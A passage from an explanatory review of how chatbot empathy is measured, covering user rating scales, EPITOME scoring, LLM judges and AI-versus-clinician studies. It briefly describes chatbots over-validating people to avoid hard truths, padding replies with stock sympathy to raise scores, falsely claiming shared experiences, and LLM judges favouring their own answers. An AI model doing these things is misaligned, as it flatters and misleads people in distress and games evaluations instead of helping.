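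After each conversation, users rated every chatbot reply from "very poor" to "very good", first for overall empathy and then on seven dimensions, any of which they could mark as not applicable. Affective understanding means recognising the user's feelings, and cognitive understanding means grasping their point of view and goals. Response appropriateness includes offering advice at the right time. Prosocial expression means showing concern and a desire to help, and interest means showing curiosity. Contextual understanding means taking the user's circumstances into account, and relational continuity means remembering and using what the user said before.

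Most psychologists would call affective understanding, as defined here, cognitive empathy, because recognising a feeling doesn't require sharing it. Suh and colleagues chose this definition because they consider it irrelevant whether the chatbot shares anyone's feelings. Like the PETS, their scale has no item on shared feeling. A high "affective" score on either scale means that users felt the chatbot had noticed their emotions and responded well to them.

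Users considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies. Where all seven dimensions applied, they rated about one reply in eight "poor" or "very poor" on at least one dimension. Conversations with such a reply scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on the five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. The unadjusted difference was large (d = 1.14).

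One user was worried about making progress on several projects, and the chatbot listed seven suggestions. When the user said this was overwhelming, the chatbot apologised and offered three more. The user rated that reply "poor" and called its empathy "superficial". A single score at the end of the conversation would have recorded the user's disappointment but not when it began.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that one bad reply spoils a conversation. Users rated individual replies only after the conversation had ended, so someone who came away annoyed may have given earlier replies lower ratings. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns compared with 9.5, perhaps because people kept trying to get a better answer. Researchers would have to insert poor replies at random to establish that they make conversations worse.

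### Whether people rate affective and cognitive empathy separately

Ratings on the seven dimensions mostly rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of a scale's consistency, approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly. It was 0.96 for ratings of individual replies and 0.94 for ratings of whole conversations. Only 8.4% of the fully rated replies were rated poor on one dimension and good on another. The two PETS factors are also strongly correlated, at 0.84 in the final model.

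Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, tested the distinction in a survey of 1,343 people in seven countries who used chatbots for emotional support. They wrote separate sets of statements for affective empathy, cognitive empathy and anthropomorphism (seeing the chatbot as humanlike). One statement about affective empathy was that the chatbot "shows emotional involvement when I share my problems". One about cognitive empathy was that it took the user's feelings into account before replying, and one about anthropomorphism was that using it sometimes felt like talking to a person.

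Amat-Lefort and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of the sample. Eleven statements from the three sets loaded on a single factor, with loadings between 0.59 and 0.74, which they named "Humanlikeness". A model with this merged factor fitted the other half of the sample well. They conclude that users form one impression of whether a chatbot feels human, and that scales which separate empathy from anthropomorphism may rely on distinctions that users don't make.

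This is good evidence that the ratings are correlated, but it doesn't show that people cannot tell the two kinds of empathy apart. Amat-Lefort and colleagues do not report how well a model with three separate factors would have fitted, and it might have fitted better. They also analysed the empathy statements together with statements about privacy, bias and personalisation. Affective and cognitive empathy resemble each other much more than either resembles privacy, so an analysis that sorts all the statements into four factors is likely to group the two kinds of empathy together.

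The smaller loadings show traces of a distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. The cognitive statements also loaded to some extent on personalisation (0.29 to 0.44), more than any of the affective ones did (0.18 to 0.27). Most of the anthropomorphic statements also loaded somewhat on privacy, while the affective ones hardly did. The choice of items matters too. Amat-Lefort and colleagues classed the PETS item about coping with an emotional situation as cognitive empathy, although it belongs to emotional responsiveness in the PETS. Before anyone answered the questionnaire, they also split one PETS factor across two constructs, assigning the item about understanding the user's goals to personalisation and the item about trust to a separate trust scale.

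Two ratings can vary together across users without responding to the same causes. Tall children tend to be heavy, but a change of diet can alter a child's weight without altering their height. Similarly, people who like their chatbot may rate it highly for both understanding and warmth, even though a particular change would affect only one of the ratings. Telling people that a machine wrote the reply had this effect in the experiments that Harvard D3 summarised. The melanoma scores also diverged when the question changed from fear to genetics. So people seem able to rate understanding and warmth separately when the two differ, though in everyday use the ratings mostly move together. A more direct test would give people replies that are accurate but cool, or warm but mistaken, and see whether their ratings reflect the difference.

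### Reliability, halo effects and symptom change

Many studies ask only one question about empathy. Of the five studies in Sanjeewa's review that measured a chatbot's empathy directly, three used a single rating per reply, and one of those three allowed only yes or no. With one question, researchers cannot check whether a person answers related questions consistently, or tell which part of empathy the person had in mind. In the SENSE-7 data, users' overall empathy rating agreed most closely with their rating of affective understanding (kappa 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and least with relational continuity (0.54). When people rate "empathy" without further guidance, they seem to think mainly of whether the chatbot noticed their feelings. But if seven questions give almost the same answer, researchers who need only a rough overall score may lose little by asking one.

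Longer scales give more consistent results. The PETS has an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.96 for emotional responsiveness and 0.87 for understanding and trust. When 51 people rated the scenarios again after 12 weeks, their scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.92 for emotional responsiveness and 0.67 for understanding and trust. These figures show that people answer consistently, but not that their answers are about empathy.

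Empathy ratings may partly reflect a halo effect, in which a general liking for something raises the ratings of all its qualities. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, Humanlikeness had an estimated correlation of 0.73 with perceived privacy, although there is no obvious reason why a warmer chatbot should store data more safely. SENSE-7 users who gave high empathy ratings also tended to say that the task had succeeded (a correlation of 0.62) and that they would use the chatbot again (0.60). These links may be partly real, since a reply based on an accurate reading of the user's problem is more likely to solve it. The wording of the scales may also make ratings rise together, because every PETS item is positive and some people tend to agree with any statement.

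One result suggests that PETS scores don't just reflect how much people liked a system. The questionnaire's two factors had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.13 with a standard questionnaire on ease of use, but of between 0.39 and 0.53 with scales for mutual understanding and emotional connection. If people had simply been giving high marks to systems they liked, the ease-of-use scores should have risen too. Another weakness is harder to dismiss, which is that the empathic scenarios used in testing differed from the others in much besides empathy. For example, the empathic robot talked, blushed and gestured, while its counterpart was a smartphone app with a touchscreen. The two kinds of scenario differed greatly in emotional responsiveness (d = 2.65), but some of that difference could reflect the contrast between a talking companion and an ordinary app. Two chatbots that both write fluent,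 kindly prose would be much harder to tell apart. The SENSE-7 ratings may reflect this difficulty, as 604 of the 672 conversations that the researchers prepared for release averaged "good" or "very good".

Nobody has yet tested whether scores on any of these scales predict who gets better, which is the most important check for mental health. Schmidmaier and colleagues left predictive validity to future work. Suh and colleagues compared their ratings with users' engagement, and Lee and colleagues compared theirs with other opinions about the same chatbots. Amat-Lefort and colleagues linked Humanlikeness to users' perceived benefits, but all the answers came from one survey at one time. They also dropped the statements closest to a change in symptoms, including one about feeling calmer after using the chatbot, because these did not fit neatly into a single factor. In Sanjeewa's review of 19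 studies, the two that used the PHQ were not among the five that measured empathy directly, so none could have linked empathy to PHQ scores.

To test whether empathy ratings predict recovery, researchers would need repeated measurements. They could have users of a mental health chatbot complete the PETS in the second week and the PHQ-9 at the start, in the second week and at the end. The second-week PHQ-9 would help them account for users who rate the chatbot more generously because they already feel better.

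## Scoring empathy from the text of a reply

Questionnaires such as the PETS require a respondent who has used the chatbot or can imagine using it. A researcher studying old forum replies has only the text, so a third party, either a person or a program, has to score it. The score describes expressed empathy and depends on rules about which words count as empathic.

### EPITOME's three scores

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) set out one widely used set of rules, called EPITOME, in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They designed it for online forums where untrained volunteers answer strangers' posts. A rater reads a post and a reply, then gives the reply three scores from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). "Emotional reactions" are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. "Interpretations" communicate an understanding of what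 the person feels or is going through. "Explorations" ask about feelings or experiences that the post left out. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the levels with replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
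| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply shows a weak emotional reaction if it only implies concern, and a strong one if it names the emotion. A reply that offers only advice or facts scores 0 on all three measures, even if it is useful.

A reply to the woman in the car park might read, "You'll get through this. It must be exhausting to act fine at work all day. How are things now?" The reassurance implies concern but names no emotion, so emotional reactions score 1. The remark about exhaustion names a specific feeling, so interpretations score 2. The question is generic, so explorations score 1, and the total is 4 out of 6. If the reply opened with "I feel so sad for you" instead, emotional reactions would rise to 2 and the total to 5, although that sentence would suit almost anyone with bad news. The remark about exhaustion would still score 2 even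 if she wasn't acting but dreaded her manager, because the rater knows only what she wrote.

Researchers now usually use emotional reactions as a stand-in for affective empathy. Sharma and colleagues classed them as the emotional part of empathy and the other two mechanisms as cognitive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same match and calls EPITOME a "convenient bridge" between theory and scoring. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) labels the emotional reactions score "affective". This use is probably largely due to convenience, since anyone can download the Reddit data and the scoring software, which researchers still use to rate new systems, as in *RE-LLM* (2026). But the match is loose, because warmth and concern are closer to empathic concern than to shared feeling, and "Everything will be fine" expresses no shared feeling. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*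 (2025) instead uses all three scores, including emotional reactions, to measure cognitive empathy.

Some evidence suggests that the scores capture something forum users care about. Sharma and colleagues ran their software on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer support network. Strongly empathic replies got 45% more likes from the people they answered than replies with no empathy. Strong explorations were an exception. They got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies, so a single total would hide the difference between consoling people and getting them to talk. These are correlations, and a like is very weak evidence that a reply helped.

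### A scale for outside observers

In *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, Concannon and Tomalin (2023) complain that developers call chatbots empathetic on almost any evidence. The developers of XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion chatbot, used the number of turns per conversation as evidence of empathy. Concannon and Tomalin object that people can also play a computer game all day without the game being empathetic.

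The Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication is adapted from the Therapist Empathy Scale, which observers use to rate therapists. It replaces references to tone of voice with references to vocabulary and syntax. An observer reads a whole conversation and rates ten items, including concern, warmth, responsiveness, and acceptance of the person's feelings, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extensively"). The scale uses observers rather than users because several observers can rate the same conversation, while users can rate only their own, and a chatbot seldom gives two users the same reply.

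Concannon and Tomalin's scale and EPITOME divide empathy differently. The scale classes warmth as "attitudinal" and understanding a person's feelings as affective. EPITOME classes warmth as an emotional reaction, which is affective, and understanding as an interpretation, which is cognitive. So the same warm but vague reply could score high on "affective empathy" in one study and low in another.

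Concannon and Tomalin also added an item called fallacy avoidance, which lowers a chatbot's score if it claims experiences it could not have had. A chatbot can say that some people find chamomile tea helps them sleep, but not that it helps the chatbot sleep. EPITOME instead rewards claims of shared experience, giving a 2 for interpretations to a reply whose writer describes having anxiety attacks too. Such a claim may comfort people when it comes from another sufferer, but it is false from a chatbot. Concannon and Tomalin published their scale before validating it, and said the next step should be a large study of how consistently observers apply it.

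### How a program produces a score

Human scoring is slow, so researchers often automate it, mainly by training a classifier or prompting a language model to score the replies.

A classifier learns from replies that people have already scored. Sharma and colleagues had eight trained crowdworkers score 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, then trained a separate classifier for each of the three mechanisms. Each classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that represents text as lists of numbers, to process the post and the reply separately. It then adds information from the post to the numbers for the reply, calculates the probability of each score (0, 1 or 2), and outputs the most likely one. Training adjusts the network to match the crowdworkers' scores as closely as possible.

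On Reddit replies not used in its training, the classifier for emotional reactions agreed with the crowdworkers 79% of the time. A program that always answered 0 would have been right about 66% of the time, because about that share of the Reddit replies contained no emotional reaction. When Sharma and colleagues removed the post and trained the classifier on replies alone, its accuracy hardly changed, though it did somewhat worse on the rarer scores. The classifier seems to detect mainly whether a reply sounds warm, and much less whether it suits the person who wrote the post. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites another study in which models tended to make little use of the message being answered. The software also misclassified "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

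A language-model judge needs no special training. Researchers give a general model such as Gemini the conversation, a question and a rating scale, usually with instructions and a few scored examples, and it writes a number. Its rating can depend on more than particular words. In *Detection != Reliable Control*, GPT-4o gave almost the same rating to two replies to someone whose sibling had stopped speaking to them. The replies had little vocabulary in common, but both apologised or sympathised, reassured and offered comfort.

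The instructions also reflect assumptions about what good support is. One prompt from a Northwestern University study instructs the model to look for open questions, validation before problem-solving, and no unrequested advice. Many counsellors would agree with these criteria, but a person who wanted a practical answer might not.

### Experts, lay raters and models compared

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models agree with people when judging empathy. The study used 50 conversations from each of four datasets, in which a person tries to support someone who has described a problem. Empathetic Dialogues contains short chats between crowdworkers about emotional situations. EPITOME contains posts and replies from Reddit. In Perceived Empathy, people described a complicated situation aloud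 and a stranger wrote back. In Lend an Ear, participants spent four minutes supporting a partner with a worry about work.

Each dataset had its own questions, 21 in total. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the study, answered every question about the conversations it applied to. Crowdworkers, some with up to an hour of training, gave the lay ratings. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. Their ratings were similar, so the main results use Gemini's.

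Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of the kappa used for SENSE-7, weighted so that a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and lay raters | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
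| Would feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Overall, Gemini's ratings agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' ratings agreed with one another, and much better than lay raters' did. (The article's discussion gives the lay median as 0.20, but the median of the 21 published values is 0.33.) The comparison with agreement between experts slightly favors Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, but compared the experts with each other in pairs.

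Experts agreed most on features visible in the text, such as whether the helper asked a question or gave advice, and agreed poorly on whether a reply communicated understanding. Their agreement on emotional reactions, the usual proxy for affective empathy, fell in between. This was the only question on which briefly trained lay raters reached the level of agreement typical among experts, and they did slightly better than Gemini. The study therefore gives no reason other than cost to prefer a model to lay raters for scoring emotional reactions.

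The models were poor at recognising when a helper dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts agreed moderately with each other on this, but Gemini's agreement with them was only 0.17, and GPT-4o and Claude did no better. In one conversation, the helper answered a complaint with "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody shares, while one lay rater thought it validated the person's emotions. Dismissal may be the most important thing for a judge to catch when someone is in distress, so a high average across 21 questions is not very reassuring.

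Kumar and colleagues studied only supportive replies written by people, leaving out the AI replies in the Perceived Empathy dataset. Their results therefore don't show how well a model judges text written by another model or by itself.

### A classifier that missed the experts' empathy

Shehab, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) scored AI replies and got much worse results from an automatic method. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, they put 14 patient questions about jaw disorders to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Eight dental specialists rated the empathy of the 42 answers as 0 (none), 1 (empathetic) or 2 (highly empathetic). The specialists had no examples or practice session to align their standards.

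The specialists' agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.62. An ICC estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from disagreement)

If the specialists agreed on the score for each answer, the ICC would be 1. An ICC of 0.62 means that 62% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the other 38% comes from strict or lenient specialists and other inconsistencies. Shehab and colleagues call the figure "combined" without specifying whether it describes one specialist's ratings or the average of all eight. The average is more reliable because averaging cancels out some of the disagreement. If the figure describes the average, a standard formula gives a reliability of only about 0.17 for a single specialist (0.62 ÷ (8 − 7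 × 0.62)).

They also trained a classifier on the EPITOME data, using BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa. It matched the human scores for 74% of the forum replies held back for checking. Specialists had rated 27 of the jaw answers empathetic and three highly empathetic, but the classifier scored 23 of the 27 and one of the three as 0. Claude wrote all six answers that it scored above 0. The article's figures need some caution, because it reports that both the specialists and the classifier scored 18 other answers as 0, but only 12 of the 42 answers remain.

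The scoring method probably accounts for some of the mismatch. The classifier scored answers one sentence at a time, so a kind opening could not affect the score of the explanation that followed. Shehab and colleagues had also removed punctuation, including the question marks that help identify an exploration. The classifier was trained on forum exchanges in which people consoled one another, whereas these answers were mostly medical information. EPITOME scores such information as 0 by rule, but a dentist may well find a clear, patient explanation empathetic.

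The example sentences suggest that the classifier relied on familiar phrases. Both examples that scored 2 began with "I'm sorry". A sentence that described the condition as common but included "it can be frustrating" scored 0. Another, which said orthodontic treatment might not be a cure, scored 1 despite showing no obvious empathy.

This does not contradict the Northwestern results, because a small classifier trained on forum posts and applied to dentistry differs from a large language model given the whole conversation and detailed instructions. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast in 155 conversations about news articles. Users rated chatbots as less empathic than human partners, and GPT-4o's ratings showed the same difference, but three of five trained empathy models detected none. This is an easier test than it seems, since GPT-4o could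 match users on which group was more empathic overall without agreeing with them about each conversation.

### Stock phrases, self-preference and the missing recipient

A writer can easily raise a reply's empathy score without learning anything about the person. When Sharma and colleagues gave three volunteers feedback from their software, the average total score for the volunteers' replies rose from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. One reply had originally only suggested meditation. The rewritten version made the same suggestion after saying that the writer had struggled with the same thing and that "it really pains me to hear" about it. A volunteer might have meant this, but a chatbot can add the same words to every reply, and AI replies do tend to follow a template, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). A chatbot trained to maximise its EPITOME score would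 probably produce more sentences of this kind.

A higher score does not always mean a better reply, because none of the 21 questions in the Northwestern study lowers the score for over-validation, and several reward validation. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Matthew Groh, a co-author of the study, gives the example of telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" to avoid a hard truth. He thinks models still need to learn appropriate confrontation from human experts, but a scoring scheme that treats all validation as good cannot help them learn it.

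When a model judges AI replies, it may also favour its own. A model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are good, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each model gave its own medical answers with the rank other models gave them. It found self-preference in every judge, to varying degrees. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that raw scores can mislead. Several of its ten judges appeared to favour their own work and two appeared to mark it down, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that the bias can extend to models from the same family. It is therefore uncertain how much self-preference affects empathy scores, but researchers can guard against it by using judges from several developers and checking some of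 their scores against people's.

Ratings from other judges cannot replace the recipient's own. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that expressed empathy may differ from what the person seeking help perceives, and explained that asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. The Perceived Empathy dataset contains recipients' own ratings of how understood, validated or cared for a reply made them feel. Experts' ratings of the same replies agreed with these at a median kappa of only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for lay raters. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters came closer partly because both they and the recipients tended to give high marks. Even so, the experts, whose ratings Gemini matched closely, agreed with recipients at a level close to chance.

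Recipients' reports may also miss effects on behavior. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot with different levels of empathy. The 13 people who used them over six weeks struggled to tell them apart, and often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their step counts rose more, on average, with the more empathic versions. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to measure users' behavior as well as their opinions.

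## Rating studies that compare AI replies with human ones

The best-known evidence that chatbots sound more empathic than doctors comes from a 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues. They had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that verified physicians had answered for free on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Licensed health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them, and scored each from 1 to 5 for "empathy or bedside manner". According to Quartz, the evaluators judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers, and preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time.

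Other researchers often repeat the result as a ratio. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that the professionals rated ChatGPT's answers "9.8 times more empathetic". That number is 45.1% divided by 4.6%, so it compares the shares of answers that reached a threshold and doesn't mean that ChatGPT showed ten times as much empathy. A different threshold would give a different ratio. If both sets of scores followed equally wide bell curves and the threshold were one standard deviation lower, about 81% of ChatGPT's answers and 25% of the physicians' would have reached it. The ratio would then be about 3, which is still a large gap.

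### Fifteen studies pooled

Many researchers have since repeated the comparison with other professionals and chatbots. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 such studies from 2023 and 2024, including the one by Ayers. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The two exceptions were both about dermatology.

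Thirteen studies had figures that could be pooled (a slightly different 13, since they include one of the dermatology studies). All of them tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled standardised mean difference, which is on the same scale as Cohen's d, was 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would score higher than a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73% of the time.

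The individual results varied enormously, as seven of the 13 show:

| What the replies answered | Human writers | Raters | Difference (positive favours ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | Lay people and health professionals | 2.08 |
| Medical questions on Reddit | Volunteer physicians | Health professionals | 1.91 |
| Mental health questions on social media | Licensed mental health professionals | A psychology undergraduate and an intern | 0.97 |
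| Queries at an outpatient reception | Reception nurses | Lay people and health professionals | 0.79 |
| Messages to an internal medicine service | The patients' own clinicians | Health professionals | 0.48 |
| Emails about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | Patients standing in for the sender | 0.15 |
| Dermatology questions | The patients' own dermatologists | Lay people and physicians | −0.99 |

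Chance accounts for very little of this variation (the I² statistic, which estimates the share due to real differences between studies, was 97%). GPT-4 led by 1.03 across nine studies, while GPT-3.5's lead of 0.51 across four studies was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the GPT-4 results varied so much that the true difference in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to about 2. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures describe the chatbots of 2023 and 2024.

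Only one of the pooled studies concerned mental health support. In that study, GPT-4 scored 0.60 points higher than licensed professionals on a five-point question about empathic concern, which is a large difference. But only two people rated the replies, and neither was a qualified therapist or the person who had asked for help.

Later reviews also found higher ratings for AI replies. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). This adds little independent support, because the review drew on some of the same studies, including the one by Ayers. Ong and his coauthors reviewed psychology experiments and estimated a smaller difference of 0.54 from 19 comparisons, all of which favoured AI.

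### Length, forum doctors and third-party raters

Quartz attributes ChatGPT's lead in the Reddit study to length. The physicians wrote a median of 52 words per answer, and ChatGPT wrote 211. A doctor can explain in 52 words that a rash is harmless, but that leaves little room to acknowledge the patient's fear. One of the 15 studies tested the effect of length by having medical students rate a full and a brief version of ChatGPT's replies about breast reconstruction. The full replies scored significantly higher than those of the surgical staff, but the brief ones did not.

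Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Emma Gueorguieva and colleagues had people with a psychology background answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and their replies averaged 234 words. Two of the three language models wrote much less (Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and Qwen2.5 averaged 166), yet raters found their replies more empathic, with a d of 0.37 for Llama and 0.45 for Qwen. These leads are about half of the pooled 0.87. Some of ChatGPT's lead over doctors may therefore come from the doctors writing in a hurry, which people doing a paid or assigned writing task would not be.

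The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid, had other patients to see, and couldn't open the records of the people they were answering. Their replies may be poor evidence of how they talk to their own patients. In only two of the 15 studies did clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. ChatGPT led by 0.48 in one, and the dermatologists led by 0.99 in the other. Two studies can't establish that knowing the patient closes the gap, especially since the dermatologists were compared with the older GPT-3.5. But these studies are the closest to ordinary care, and both results were well below the average.

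All the raters in the 15 studies were third parties. Some were patients with the illness in question, who may judge differently from doctors but were still rating replies to other people's questions. In a study of questions about lupus, patients and rheumatologists both rated replies from 0 to 10, and the size of GPT-4's lead depended on which group did the rating. In Chinese, the rheumatologists put GPT-4 ahead by 0.48 points, while the patients' preference for it (0.18 points) could have been due to chance. In English, the patients put GPT-4 ahead by 1.32 points and the rheumatologists by only 0.13.

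Another weakness is that 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, most of which were a single question. The other study used the CARE measure, which runs from 10 to 50. ChatGPT led the neurologists by 1.38 points, the smallest lead in the pooled analysis. The study used only four emails, which is too few to conclude that better scales make the lead disappear.

Howcroft and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but they also conclude that text-based chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. The ratings don't support that conclusion, because a chatbot with the higher average can still sometimes send a dismissive reply to someone in distress, and none of the ratings came from the patients who would be harmed. Howcroft and colleagues also suggest that a lead this large may matter clinically, which is possible, but these studies did not track the recipients'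 health.

### The moves that earn high ratings

Gueorguieva and colleagues also looked at what the replies contained. They defined ten "tactics" that a reader can point to in a text, such as paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking a question and disclosing a similar experience. Annotators then marked each tactic, phrase by phrase, in 290 human replies and 303 AI replies. The AI replies nearly all used the same few tactics in much the same order. A reply to the woman in the car park that followed this template might go like this:

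| Step | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening (optional) | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry about your mother." |
| Introduction | Paraphrasing and validation, in any order | "You've been grieving since March while everyone at work assumes you're over it. It makes sense that this morning was too much." |
| Bridge (optional) | Emotional expression or encouragement | "You've shown real strength in getting this far." |
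| Body | Advice, information and more paraphrasing | "Grief often returns in waves. It might help to call a friend before you go in." |
| Second round | Validation, encouragement or a new way of seeing the problem, then more advice | "Sitting in the car isn't a failure. You could also ask about a phased return." |

This template, or a shorter version of it, matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies, but only 40% of the human ones. In the AI replies it matched, it accounted for 85% to 92% of the content. Since the researchers had found the template by searching these same replies, they also tested it on a fresh set of 1,000 Reddit posts, with replies from three newer models. It matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies, but only 6% of the human comments used for comparison, which were the top-rated comment of at least 100 words on each post.

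Little of this template expresses affective empathy. The sentence about being sorry is optional, and most of the rest restates the person's situation, says their feelings make sense, or tells them what to do. If the template explains the high ratings, raters who score "empathy" are mainly rewarding signs of understanding and approval. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports a similar finding. Across four experiments, 556 people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies by trained crisis responders. The raters also thought the AI replies conveyed more understanding, validation and care. In the one experiment where the researchers report testing whether this explained the higher compassion scores, it partly did.

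But Gueorguieva and colleagues only described the replies and did not test which tactics raise a rating. Paraphrasing and giving advice can't explain much of the difference in ratings on their own, because the writers with a psychology background used them nearly as often as the models did. These writers paraphrased in 91% of their replies, compared with 97% to 100% for the models, and gave advice in 89%, compared with 89% to 99%. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 234 words, the same as the human ones, but contained 15.9 tactics instead of 12.2. The replies from Llama and Qwen were shorter, but they also used more tactics per word than the human replies did. Raters may prefer the AI replies because fewer of the sentences do nothing for the person. An experiment that added or removed one tactic at a time would show which ones affect ratings.

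None of the models' replies in the first set disclosed a personal experience, whereas 17% of the trained writers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. A chatbot has good reason to avoid such disclosures, because it would have to invent the experience. It has less reason to avoid questions, but only 1% to 11% of the models' replies included any. The template moves from restating the problem to solving it without checking whether the restatement was right. If the woman in the car park is really dreading her manager, a reply about waves of grief doesn't invite her to say so.

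These ratings also can't capture repetition. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a reader may not notice the template the first few times but will notice it after many exchanges. Raters score replies to many different strangers, whereas someone who confides in the same chatbot every night gets the same cadence each time. The template also fits badly when a situation calls for something other than validation, which the researchers suggest may be one source of over-validation.

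### Two-way conversations and synthetic voices

The conversations about news articles that Liu and colleagues analysed in *The Illusion of Empathy* gave the opposite result for empathy. Online workers held 96 of them with a chatbot and 59 with another person, and then rated their partners:

| Rating | Scale | Human partners | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had genuine empathy | 1 to 7 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
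| Felt the same or similar emotions (affective) | 0 to 4 | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Could see the user's point of view (cognitive) | 0 to 4 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Could identify with the situation in the article | 0 to 4 | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness | 1 to 6 | 4.23 | 4.28 |

The human partners scored higher than the chatbots on every measure of empathy, and the gap was more than twice as large for affective empathy as for cognitive empathy. Yet participants rated the chatbot conversations as better overall in the part of the data that included ratings of overall quality, where the chatbot ran on GPT-4. They also felt as close to the chatbots as to the humans. So people can enjoy a conversation and feel close to their partner without thinking the partner has much empathy.

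This result need not contradict the studies that favour AI, because Liu and colleagues asked a different question under different conditions. Their participants rated "genuine" empathy, and anyone who believes that software feels nothing is likely to give that a low score. Every message from the chatbot also began with "Bot:", which gave participants a clue that they were talking to software. In the health care studies, the source of the replies was mostly hidden from raters.

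The chatbots' instructions also put them at a disadvantage. They had to act like a highly empathetic person, but write at most two sentences, not apologise too much, and not greet people by asking how they were feeling. Two sentences leave no room for a template that paraphrases, validates, advises and then repeats. This affected their scores from the EPITOME classifiers, which were higher than people's on emotional reactions (0.52 against 0.32 out of 2) but much lower on interpretations (0.07 against 0.31), so their replies contained more warmth and less understanding. The text itself was probably less empathic in some respects, since GPT-4o also gave the chatbots lower scores without being told which replies were theirs.

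The setting also matters, because discussing a news story with a stranger is very different from asking for help. Chatbots often restate what the other person said, which may be less welcome when that person isn't in trouble. Liu and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a high rating for a single long reply doesn't guarantee high ratings in every kind of conversation, but they don't show that people in distress find chatbots less empathic than humans.

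None of these studies had raters judge a voice, including one in which a chatbot spoke to hospital outpatients but the raters read only the transcript. People who call a helpline hear hesitation, pace and tone as well as words. Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes*, created nine synthetic female voices that answered a caller to a mental health helpline, designing three to convey low empathy, three medium and three high. Each of 306 psychology students listened to three of the voices and rated their empathy.

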